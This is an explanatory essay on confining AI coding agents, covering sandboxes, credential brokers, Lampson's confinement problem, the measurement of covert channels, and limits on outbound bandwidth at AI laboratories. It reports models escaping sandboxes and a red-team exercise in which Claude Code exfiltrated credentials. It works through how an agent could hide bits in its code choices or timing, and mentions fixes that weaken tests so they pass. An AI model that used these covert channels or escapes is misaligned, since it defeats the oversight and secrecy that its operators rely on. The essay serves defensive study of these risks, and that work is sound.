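# Confining AI coding agents that need remote compute and shared state

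## What does a coding agent have to reach, and what would confining it mean?

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code through tools, over many steps, to finish a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and agents sold by GitHub and Cursor. A developer describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs the tests and returns a change for someone to review. Confining such an agent means restricting what it can read, alter and send, to limit the damage a mistake or an attack can do. This is hard mainly because the agent needs connections to outside systems to do its work.

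A model only produces text. It acts through a scaffold (also called a harness), the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and holds its permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either an answer or a tool call, such as one to list a directory. The scaffold runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer. Anthropic gives the example of telling Claude Code to fix failing tests. It might run the test suite, read the errors, find the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again.

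*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to an operating system. The model is like an untrusted user, and the scaffold is like the kernel, which decides which requests to grant. The researchers tested general-purpose assistants and left out coding agents, which they considered more tightly controlled, but the comparison fits both.

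On a developer's own machine, an agent can often run any command that the developer could. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Sandboxes range from a light wrapper around single commands to a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Network traffic leaving the sandbox is called egress, and most products control it with an allowlist, which names the only destinations it may reach.

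A sandbox rarely encloses the whole agent. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer the model extra functions through a common protocol, have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, the firewall around GitHub's Copilot cloud agent covers processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not MCP servers or configured setup steps. GitHub also concedes that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

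### An example task

Suppose a company keeps its machine-learning code in a private repository. One test trains a small model for a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) and checks that the model's error falls. After a library update the test fails, and an engineer asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent has to read the code, install the packages the code depends on, and restore compiled files from a build cache the whole team shares. Then it starts one job on a remote machine with a GPU to test the repair, and pushes a branch (a separate line of changes) for an engineer to review.

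Each step connects the agent to a system that other people or programs also use.

| The agent reaches | It reads | It writes | Who else reads what it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's interface | The model's replies | The task, source code, command output | The model's provider |
| The code host | The repository, issues, comments | A branch | Reviewers, automated builds, later agents |
| The package mirror | Other people's software | Package names and versions; new stored copies, indirectly | The mirror's operators and its other users |
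| The build cache | Files from earlier builds | Files from its own build | Later builds that restore them |
| Secrets | The keys themselves, unless a broker holds them | Requests made with those keys | The services that accept the keys |
| The remote machine | Logs and results | Code, settings, data for the job | The machine's operator, and other jobs that share its storage |

### What each connection involves

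The model usually runs on its provider's servers. Bolin explains that Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, partly so that the provider does not have to store it. Anything the agent has read, including source files and error messages, therefore routinely leaves the sandbox. What the provider keeps depends on the contract. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain API prompts and outputs by default, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible organizations can have the retained safety data sent to their own storage instead. Codex also works with any server that offers a compatible interface, so a company that runs its own model could keep this traffic in-house.

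How much the agent in the example can do on the code host depends on the product and on whether the customer has set branch protection rules. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the cloud agent is limited to the repository it is working on and to a single branch. For Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic places a proxy, an intermediary server, between the session and GitHub. The proxy rejects API requests for repositories the user has not attached and attempts to delete branches. It does not limit which branches a push can update, so the customer has to do that with protection rules on GitHub.

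A human reviews the agent's branch, but automated workflows may also build and test it, which means running what the agent wrote. GitHub doesn't run workflows triggered by its own agent's proposed changes until someone with write access approves the workflows.

Installing packages brings in software written by strangers. Many companies route installs through a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies for many users. Artifactory and Nexus are two examples, and Cursor's *Secrets & Network* covers private connections from its cloud agents to both. Without a mirror, the allowlist has to include the public registries. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions has well over a hundred entries, including code hosts, container registries and wildcard entries for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Installing a package also writes data,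 since every request sends a package name and version to the server, and a mirror that fetches a new package stores it where the next user will find it.

One way to narrow this is to separate installation from the rest of the task. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase with network access, followed by an agent phase that is offline by default. That would work for the example until the agent found that the repair needed a different library version. Wang and Zheng (2026) describe the general problem in *Sandlock*, a paper on a sandbox for agent-run code. An install step needs network access and write permissions that the following test step should not keep, and nobody knows in advance which commands the agent will choose. Wang and Zheng want the limits to tighten while the task runs.

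Shared state is any storage that one agent run can write and another run, user or system can later read. The build cache is the plainest example. In GitHub's build service, Actions, a run can restore caches from its own branch and from the default branch. GitHub's *cache action usage* warns that nobody signs or verifies the contents, and that restored files may replace files that the later run executes. A program that can write to the cache may therefore affect a run on another machine days later.

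Claude Code's cloud environments share state more narrowly. Anthropic snapshots the disk after the customer's setup script runs and starts later sessions from that snapshot for roughly seven days. Packages the agent installs during a session do not carry over.

Secrets need separate treatment because they can give an agent access to other resources. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* assumes that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network access in its environment. Keeping a key in a secure store does not help if the scaffold then copies it into the sandbox. The usual fix is a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that holds the real secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. Anthropic recommends this for high-security deployments, and its cloud environments offer a version in which a proxy adds the key after the request has left the virtual machine. The agent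 cannot copy the key because it never receives it, but the agent and every other session in the same environment can still make requests that use it.

The training test also needs more than the sandbox has. A Claude Code cloud session gets about four virtual processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 30 gigabytes of disk, and Anthropic directs heavier work to hardware that the customer runs. So the agent's code runs on a second machine, with its own network connection, its own credentials and often a disk that other jobs use. Limits set on the first machine do not apply there unless someone sets them again. The user also cannot count on being able to undo what the agent does there. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them, but Anthropic points out that it cannot do the same for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

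### Secrecy, integrity and limited authority

"Confining" the agent in the example could mean three things, and they call for different controls.

- **Secrecy:** private data does not leave. Taken literally, the first call to an outside model already breaks this. The company has to decide who may receive the code, the training data and the keys, and secrecy then means that they go no further.
- **Integrity:** the agent does not corrupt shared state. Colleagues who restore from the cache or install from the mirror get what they would have got without it.
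- **Limited authority:** the agent acts only within its task. Here that means one branch and one job, with keys that work for nothing else.

An agent that started forty GPU jobs where one would do could go far beyond its task without leaking or corrupting anything. The confinement problem, posed by the computer scientist Butler Lampson in 1973, is about secrecy. Capability-based design mainly limits authority, by giving a program specific permissions rather than all of its user's permissions.

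A control can serve one aim directly and another only as a side effect. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced an example in June. Until then, certain workflows that an outsider could trigger, for instance by commenting on an issue, could write to the default branch's cache. If the outsider could also influence the code in such a workflow, they could plant files in the cache. A trusted workflow with access to production secrets would later restore and run those files. GitHub made cache access read-only for the workflows that outsiders could trigger. This directly protects the cache's integrity, and it protects the production secrets because corrupted files were the route to them. It doesn't keep the cache itself secret. Anyone who can open a pull request (a proposed change) can still read the base branch's caches, and GitHub tells users to keep credentials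 out of them.

### Where the risk comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents by source. The first is user misuse, malicious or careless. The engineer in the example might tell the agent to get around a check that is slowing the work down. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It adds that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The third is external attackers, who may attack the scaffold and its proxies by conventional means or attack through the model.

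Most attacks through the model are prompt injections, in which the agent reads a piece of text and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists web pages, issue descriptions and a dependency's README file as places where such text can appear. Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of files in the same prompt. All four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested mix trusted and untrusted data in this way.

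Training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Wang and Zheng attribute the danger to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, and note that a legitimate step often needs all three. The training-test repair, for example, needs a private repository, third-party packages and a network connection.

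In practice the three sources are hard to tell apart. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a ready-made prompt. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker had written the instruction, a user had entered it and the model had carried it out, so a safeguard that looked for departures from the user's wishes would have found none. Blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would have stopped the transfer, without anyone having to work out who was at fault.

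A limit in the environment can be a binding control, one that restricts what the agent can do whatever it tries, unless the control itself is defective. This is the main argument for putting limits there. Asking the user to approve each action depends instead on someone judging it correctly. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved roughly 93% of requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

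Such a limit does not prevent the agent from misusing the access it keeps. The agent in the example is allowed to push a branch, and no sandbox rule can distinguish a sound fix from one that weakens the test so that it passes. The company still depends on the engineer who reviews the change to catch a bad fix.

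## What does the confinement problem say can be guaranteed?

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a program, the customer, that uses a second program, the service, which may not be trustworthy. The service's owner may have built it to collect other people's data. The customer might, for instance, send its accounts to a service that calculates the tax due. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing anything about those accounts to anyone except the customer.

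Access control alone does not solve the confinement problem. It can keep the service away from files the customer never offered, but the customer has to hand over the accounts to get an answer. Lampson saw that the service could also do harm by calculating incorrectly. He left that aside because he knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, and because wrong answers at least leave the customer with evidence, which a leak generally does not.

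Lampson's standard is that any program, once confined, must be unable to leak information. The guarantee therefore cannot depend on the program being trustworthy or well written. This suits coding agents, since nobody can list in advance everything a model might do. But a company that pays for a coding agent also needs it to keep working while confined, which Lampson did not require.

In the training-test repair, the company is the customer and the agent is the service. The owner's role is harder to assign because the model's provider, the obvious candidate, receives the code anyway, under contract. The main threat is outsiders who want the data and can observe something the agent writes or does, such as an attacker who planted an instruction in a dependency or another user of the machine with the GPU.

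### Seven leaks in three classes

Lampson sorted the channels through which a service can leak information into three classes. A storage channel is storage that the service can write and an outsider can read. A legitimate channel is an output the service has to produce, such as a bill, in which it can encode extra information. A covert channel is a path that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load a program puts on a machine.

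| Lampson's leak | Class | Possible counterpart in the training-test repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The service remembers the data until its owner calls it | Storage | Notes the agent commits to the repository, which later sessions read |
| 1. It writes a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | An entry in the shared build cache |
| 2. It creates a temporary file and lets its owner read it | Storage | Scratch files on the remote machine's shared disk |
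| 3. It sends a message to a process its owner controls | Storage | A request to an outside server |
| 4. It encodes data in the bill | Legitimate | The pushed branch |
| 5. It signals by holding shared files open or leaving them closed | Storage | A lock on a shared disk or cache |
| 6. It varies its use of the machine | Covert | The GPU job's effect on other jobs |

Leak 5 shows how easily a designer can overlook storage. Some operating systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. Even if the service only reads the file, the service's owner can try to open it for writing and learn from the refusal that the service is using it. Lampson's fix is to switch the confined service to a private copy whenever someone else tries to write to the file, so the writer can't tell that the service was reading it.

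The signal in leak 6 is faint and noisy, because other programs also affect the machine's speed. Lampson pointed out that noise only slows the sender down. With suitable coding, a message gets through reliably as long as the service has any effect on performance. An engineer writing on Multicians, a history site for the Multics operating system, recalls the more general lesson that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel if one program can get a different result because of what another does.

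Lampson said his list contained every channel he could think of. He doubted that any rigorous method could find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. His rules can guarantee only that the channels someone has identified are blocked.

### Isolating the program, or trusting what it calls

Lampson's first requirement is that a confined program keep no memory of its own between calls. Claude Code's cloud sessions come fairly close, since Anthropic gives each one a fresh virtual machine. But anything the agent commits to the repository, including instruction files that Claude Code loads, carries over to later sessions that start from the same branch.

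The simplest rule that would then guarantee confinement is total isolation, which means the program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". He counted as a call any transfer of control that the confined program causes, including requests to the operating system. A program can cause leak 5 just by asking to open a file, and leak 6 by doing even less, since any running program uses memory and processor time that the system has to step in to share out.

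Some products come close to this rule but don't meet it. OpenAI removes the customer's secrets before the offline phase of a Codex cloud task, but the scaffold still has to call the model. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can still reach the company's API when network access is disabled, and that data may leave the virtual machine that way. GitHub traffic also continues, because it goes through a separate proxy at every access level. The agent in the example could therefore still send private code out, even though installing a new library would fail.

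Lampson's alternative, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. Trust here means the customer believes that the called program will not leak the data or help the confined program leak it. Lampson needed the exception for trusted programs because the supervisor, the core of the operating system, cannot itself be confined.

The package mirror is a called program, so the company has to trust it or confine it. Companies usually trust a mirror to supply the right software. Trust in Lampson's sense is more demanding, because it requires that one user's requests not affect what another user can observe. An ordinary mirror fails this requirement when it stores a newly fetched package. (A later section covers a 2026 incident in which a mirror was used as a message board.) The mirror also calls public registries to fetch packages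 it lacks, so by transitivity the company would have to trust those too.

To confine the mirror instead, the company could load it with a fixed set of packages, cut its outside connection and stop requests from changing anything that other users can see. The repair would then succeed only if someone had predicted which library version it needed. The GPU job is easier to confine, because the company can run it without network access and on a disk that no other job uses. The company cannot confine the model's provider, so it has to trust the provider or run its own model.

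Lampson's definition of a call is broad enough to also cover programs the agent never contacts directly. A push that triggers an automated build transfers control to the build, and a comment can also trigger automation. Claude Code may reply to reviewers when it watches a pull request, and Anthropic warns that in some repositories a comment can deploy infrastructure. Under transitivity, the company using the agent would have to trust or confine that automation before letting the agent comment.

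### The branch as a bill

For outputs that the service must produce, and for covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into the channel. Customers would then set the price on their own bills, but Lampson pointed out that the service can refuse the job. Purchase orders already work this way. The vendor publishes its rates, the customer calculates the amount, and the vendor accepts or declines. Without masking, a strict format for bills can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

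In the example, the pushed branch corresponds to the bill, and the company can set some of its properties in advance. Anthropic's proxy rejects pushes of anything other than a branch. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an earlier design in which the proxy also checked that a push went only to the configured branch. That check is now left to the customer's branch rules, and Anthropic notes that a rule does not stop the agent if the GitHub access that the customer connected can bypass it. These controls determine the output's destination and form but not its contents.

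The analogy fails here because a customer can compute a bill from published rates, but an engineer who could specify every line of a bug fix in advance would not need the agent. A fix can also hide far more information than a bill. Suppose the agent makes 130 choices in writing the fix, each between two equally good options, such as two clear names for a variable. Those choices can encode 130 bits, enough for a 128-bit key, and the code will still work and read well. An automatic formatter can remove choices of layout, but not choices of wording and design.

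The analogy also overstates the risk of a leak in one respect. In Lampson's problem, the service's owner must get a copy of the bill, but results returned to the customer are not a leak. The branch counts as a result if only the company's own engineers read it, and is like the bill only when someone else gets a copy, such as a contractor, an outside build service or, in an open-source project, the public. To keep its data secret, the company will probably achieve more by limiting who reads the branch than by trying to control what is in it.

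### Closing covert channels, or narrowing them

A customer can specify how much load a service should put on a machine, but the service may not comply. Lampson therefore required the supervisor to make the service's behaviour match the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the service down or generating disk activity it did not request. In the example, the company could reserve a GPU machine for exactly ten minutes per job. A job that finished in four minutes would hold the machine for another six, so other users would see no difference in when it became free.

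Lampson warned that this could take substantial resources. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead but expected closing covert ones to bring a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". According to slides from Purdue University, closing timing channels would require giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this was possible, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. An agent that exchanges messages with other machines also has an outside source of time. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, many covert channels in computers that hold data at several levels of secrecy come from how those computers allocate resources, and the alternatives are less efficient.

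Lampson's easier option was to accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity, the amount of information it can carry. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) analyses one way to do this for timing, by holding messages back and releasing them only at fixed intervals. If the company released at most one standard notice every ten minutes, an observer would learn from each interval only whether a notice came, which is one bit per interval, or 144 bits a day.

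### When one bit is enough

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a bound like this may not protect the customer from serious harm. The argument starts with a case where masking is unavailable. The code that produces the bill belongs to an old proprietary program that the customer can neither inspect nor run, and she can judge only whether an amount looks plausible. Her only remaining guarantee is that the owner learns no more than the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages.

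Now suppose that the service and the owner can both reason, and share enough background knowledge to settle on the same choice without discussing it. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. For example, two people who have to meet in a strange city may both go to the main railway station. Similarly, the service and the owner may both see that one fact in the customer's file matters more than the rest, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan. The channel then has to carry only the answer, and a yes or no takes one bit. A strategic sender, which chooses its output for the effect it will have, has a reason to pick that bit out of the record, whereas an ordinary program does not.

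Schroeder de Witt concludes that a bound on leaked bits supports a bound on harm only if the customer can establish at least one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is roughly the number of bits it takes on average to state it.

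Suppose the company's private repository shows whether its next product will be late, and outsiders put the chance of a delay at 10%. A trader can bet that the company's shares will fall. The bet gains $1 million if there is a delay and loses $200,000 if there is none. Without inside information, the bet loses $80,000 on average, so the trader doesn't make it. Now suppose the agent sends the trader one bit, showing whether there will be a delay, by choosing between two equally good fixes in code that the company publishes. The trader then bets only when a delay is coming, and the expected profit rises from zero to $100,000. One bit about a random 128-bit key would be almost useless by comparison, because it would only improve the odds of guessing the key from one in 2¹²⁸ to one in 2¹²⁷.

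### How far the argument reaches

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that information-flow researchers already knew that the size of a leak need not match the harm it does, and does not claim a new theory of communication. Results from that field also limit the argument. Issa and colleagues proved that a signal with two possible values can at most double a receiver's chance of correctly guessing any discrete fact that depends on the secret. More generally, a leak of *k* bits multiplies the chance by at most 2ᵏ. This limit holds whatever code the sender uses, even if the receiver picks the fact after seeing the signal.

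They extended the result to any payoff that never falls below zero, so one bit can at most double the damage an outsider could expect to do by acting blindly. This limit does not apply to the trader, because a wrong bet loses money. Betting blindly was not worthwhile, so the trader would not have bet without the leak. A bound on bits therefore limits how much a leak can add to the harm done by an outsider who would have attacked anyway, but not the harm done by one who would otherwise have done nothing.

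The entropy condition also needs care, because a channel can appear to satisfy it and still help an attacker guess the fact. A fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit. A channel that carries one bit but flips it 11% of the time has a capacity of about half a bit, so it appears to satisfy the condition. Yet a receiver who trusts the received bit will be right 89% of the time. Capacity measures how much can be sent reliably, but an attacker may need only a better guess. Schroeder de Witt's stricter wording elsewhere in the note, that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact, is the safer test.

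The argument also assumes a receiver who is watching and can interpret the signal. An agent that copies a key into a log by mistake has no such receiver, and nothing steers its leak towards the most damaging fact. In a prompt injection, the attacker can be the receiver and can use the injected text to specify which fact to leak and how to signal it, so they don't need a Schelling point.

Another copy of the same model might also serve as the receiver. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models converged on the same conventions, but says the evidence that tool-using agents can build secure hidden channels is preliminary. How well independent agents coordinate seems to depend on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. Coding agents that use the same caches and repositories every day have at least shared artefacts and repeated interaction.

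The argument is much weaker when harm is spread over many bits, as Schroeder de Witt accepts. At one bit every ten minutes, the answer about the product delay takes ten minutes to send and a 128-bit key takes about 21 hours. A 50-megabyte repository would take more than 7,000 years, or several centuries if compressed tenfold. A capacity bound can therefore protect a company that mainly fears the theft of its whole codebase, even though it doesn't protect the company's product plans.

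Schroeder de Witt doubts that better monitoring will restore the link between leakage and harm as models improve. Overseers would get better at finding and narrowing channels, but agents would also get better at using whatever capacity remained. This prediction is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and it concerns facts that the agent has already read.

The company can also reduce what the agent reads. Lampson assumed that a cautious customer would give the service only what it needed for the job. The agent needs the training code and the failing test, but not the product schedule. If it cannot read the schedule, it has much less to reveal about it, whatever the capacity of the channel. The company cannot withhold the code under repair, or facts that can be learned from it, such as an unfixed security flaw.

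## How are covert channels found and measured?

A company using a coding agent needs to know which paths remain for data the agent reads to get out, and how much each path can carry. Defenders work this out through covert-channel analysis, which was developed around military computers that held data at several levels of secrecy. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) divides the work into finding the channels, estimating the maximum rate at which each could carry information, deciding how to handle each one, and documenting the result.

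Covert channel analysis is only worth doing once the ordinary routes for releasing data are under control. The center points out that a program that can release a user's data through legitimate requests does not need a covert channel. In the training-test repair, studying GPU timing would be wasted effort while the agent could still upload the repository to a file-sharing site.

### Listing what is shared

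Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) offered a systematic search that makes an analyst less likely to miss a channel but doesn't guarantee finding them all. Kemmerer used "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson, for any leak through something not normally regarded as a container for data, such as a file lock. In a storage channel, the sender changes something and the receiver detects the change. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes for the receiver.

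The method has five steps:

1. List every resource that more than one program can read or change, and break it into attributes. A file has contents, a size and a lock, and some programs may be able to see only the lock.
2. List the operations that programs can perform, such as opening or locking a file. The attributes become the rows of a table and the operations become its columns.
3. In each cell, mark whether the operation reads the attribute, modifies it, or both.
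4. Add the indirect reads. If logging in reads a password file and then updates a list of active users, anyone who reads the list may learn something about the passwords.
5. Discard the attributes that no operation reads or that none modifies. For the rest, work out whether one program could use the attribute to tell another something that the access rules forbid.

The last step can end in four ways. The two programs may already have a permitted way to communicate, the receiver may learn nothing useful, or the sender and receiver may be the same program. If none of these applies, the attribute is a potential channel. It becomes a real one only if the two programs can also coordinate their actions, and a timing channel also needs a clock. Kemmerer conceded that checking for coordination takes "imagination and insight". He demonstrated the method on a toy system with eight file operations.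 Five attributes were both readable and modifiable, and two of those were potential channels.

The method also applies to the training-test repair, with one change. The agent uses services from several companies, so the table is easier to build with columns for who can modify and who can observe each attribute than with a column for every operation.

| Shared attribute | Who can modify it | Who can observe it | Verdict on secrecy |
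|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the pushed branch | The agent | Engineers with access to the repository | Already permitted |
| Contents of the team's build cache | The agent's builds and the team's | The team's later builds | Already permitted |
| Scratch files in the agent's own virtual machine | The agent | The agent | Same program |
| Which package versions the mirror has stored | Anyone who requests a new one | Every user of the mirror | Potential storage channel |
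| Free space on the remote machine's disk | Every job on the machine | Every job on the machine | Potential storage channel |
| Job numbers in the GPU queue | Anyone who submits a job | Everyone who uses the queue | Potential storage channel if the numbers run in order; no useful information if they are random |
| How long the GPU stays busy | Whoever has a job running | Anyone waiting for it | Potential timing channel |

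The verdicts depend on who is allowed to see the code. If a contractor without access to the repository could restore files from the build cache, that row would change from a permitted flow to a leak. The verdicts also cover only secrecy, not the integrity of the build cache.

Indirect reads are easy to miss in a system like this. Suppose the training test reads a private dataset and saves processed files to the cache, and a dashboard shows the contractor how full the cache is. The contractor can't open the dataset, but the dashboard figure depends on it, so the contractor is one of the dataset's possible observers.

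The accuracy of such a table depends on the system description used to build it. The National Computer Security Center compared two versions of part of the matrix for Secure Xenix, a hardened relative of Unix, one based on the reference manuals and the other on automated analysis of the source code. The version based on the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. A company that uses a hosted code service or model usually has only the documentation, so it should expect similar gaps. Automated tools tend to report too many flows instead. One reported 117 forbidden flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms.

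### From a channel to a rate

Most shared systems have more channels than anyone can afford to close, so the next step is to estimate how fast each could carry information. For a channel that sends one bit at a time, the center's guide includes a simple formula:

B = 1 / (T_set + T_read + 2 × T_switch)

T_set is the average time the sender takes to change the attribute, T_read is the average time the receiver takes to observe it and prepare for the next bit, and T_switch is the time the computer takes to switch between programs. One Secure Xenix channel depended on whether a shared table of file records was full. On an IBM personal computer, its times were 3.05, 12.1 and 6 milliseconds, for a total of 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or about 47 bits per second. Another channel, which depended on whether a directory was empty, carried only about half a bit per second on the same machine.

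These figures are meant to be upper limits. The guide tells analysts to assume that no other programs are running, that nothing disturbs the signal, and that the sender and receiver use the fastest operations available. In practice, channels can be much slower. Kemmerer calculated a ceiling of 6,369 bits per second for a channel through a shared processor, assuming an otherwise idle machine with perfectly regular timing. The guide puts channels of this type at 5 to 300 bits per second on the fast workstations of 1993, and says background activity makes them hard to use.

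Information theory makes the effect of noise precise. In the simplest model, the binary symmetric channel, each use carries a 0 or a 1, and noise flips it with probability *p*. The capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty that noise adds to each bit. With no noise, the capacity is one bit per use. When *p* is 0.5, the received bits are no better than random guesses, so the capacity is zero. When *p* is 0.1, H(p) is about 0.47, so a channel that gets one bit in ten wrong still carries about 0.53 bits per use. A defender would have to raise the error rate to about 44% to cut the capacity to 1% of its noiseless value.

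Adding noise is therefore a weak defence unless it hides almost all of the signal. The guide cites an analysis in which extra programs, run only to disrupt a channel, removed up to about 75% of its bandwidth but slowed the system for everyone. Randomness works better when the system can apply it to the values that carry the signal. Many operating systems number running programs in order, which creates a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random can make that rate negligible with almost no overhead. The GPU queue would need to randomise its job numbers too. "Fuzzy time", which blurs the clock that programs can see, slowed one VAX system by 5–6%.

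Removing the sharing closes a channel completely. A fixed disk allowance for each job would close the free-space channel in the table, though some disk would go unused. For processors, the guide describes a scheduler that runs programs at the same time only if they have the same level of secrecy. The company could similarly run jobs together on the GPU machine only if everyone behind them is allowed to read the private repository.

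The company can also log the use of channels it leaves open. Logs may show that two programs used a channel, but not what passed through it, because the sender can encrypt the data first. The guide adds that innocent activity can look the same as a leak, and that auditing some timing channels is impractical.

### Rented machines and prompt caches

If the GPU machine belongs to a cloud provider, the other users may be strangers. Ristenpart, Tromer, Shacham and Savage (2009) estimated in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* that an attacker on Amazon's EC2 service could spend a few dollars for a 40% chance of placing a virtual machine on the same physical server as a chosen target. The attacker could then infer things about the target's activity through shared hardware, such as the processor's cache. Renting a whole physical machine removes the other customers, but the renter's own jobs still share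 it.

Model providers can create a similar channel when they cache their computation on prompts. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse part of the earlier computation and reply sooner. When customers share a cache, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) detected cache sharing between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. An observer has to guess the text to test for it, so this channel is better for confirming a suspicion than for discovering unknown source code. Giving each customer a separate cache closes the channel between customers and still speeds up replies to each customer's own repeated prompts.

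### What a rate limit protects

The US Department of Defense set thresholds for acceptable covert channel rates in its 1980s criteria for secure computers, usually called the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, because closing them could slow the system for legitimate users. Where possible, the system should be able to log the use of any channel that can exceed one bit in ten seconds.

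The National Computer Security Center later acknowledged that no specific policy justified these numbers, and that the right limit depends on the data. Its guide describes a system that processes up to 10,000 satellite images at a time. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, which the Center considered a negligible threat. The guide's second example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second could leak one of those keys in under 11 minutes.

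The same arithmetic applies to what a coding agent might read. The times below assume a channel without noise.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 10-gigabyte archive | 1 terabyte of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 25,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 25 years | 2,500 years |
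| 1 million bits per second | Under a millisecond | 22 hours | 3 months |

A channel that meets the Orange Book's standard for most settings could therefore leak a key in less than five minutes, though an archive would take too long to leak for it to matter. Noise slows this only slightly. With one bit in ten wrong, the key would take about eight minutes at one use of the channel per second. The thresholds also apply to each channel separately, although a sender may be able to use several at once.

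The company should compare the channel's rate with the time until the key expires. A 256-bit key that stays valid for 90 days is safe from complete disclosure only if the channel carries less than one bit every eight hours, which is hard to arrange on a working system. If the key expires after an hour, the limit rises to one bit every 14 seconds. The company would want a good margin in either case, because an attacker who has most of a key can guess the rest. A credential broker makes this calculation unnecessary, but neither a broker nor a rate limit protects a one-bit fact such as the product delay.

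### Limits on outbound traffic at AI laboratories

A limit on outgoing data is well suited to protecting a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because they take up a great deal of space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, a thief cannot take more than 10 gigabytes. The defender doesn't have to predict the method of attack, as long as the limit covers every way out.

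Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had placed "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth around the systems that hold its weights, but it gave no figure. The controls rely partly on security systems that detect and block unusual traffic. Anthropic aimed to reach limits so low that an attacker who had already compromised much of its network would still find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites these controls as a form of strong guarantee, which is more than Anthropic claimed for them. Anthropic did report that setting the limits had the benefit of forcing it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, an exercise similar to Kemmerer's. Its fuller report added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

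A laboratory that serves customers will find it hard to set a low limit on outgoing data. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the laboratory sends its customers one terabyte of text a day. The limit has to allow at least that much, so in principle a thief could send out the weights in a day. But this would displace every customer's replies, and somebody would notice. If the limit leaves 5% spare for busy periods, a thief who used only the spare capacity would need 20 days.

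Compression can widen that margin. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text generally compresses much better than weights. If the laboratory could shrink its outgoing text tenfold and lower the limit to match, the 20 days would become 200. The paper also sketches a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends requiring every message leaving the server to match an incoming request, so that an intruder inside could not start a transfer without outside help.

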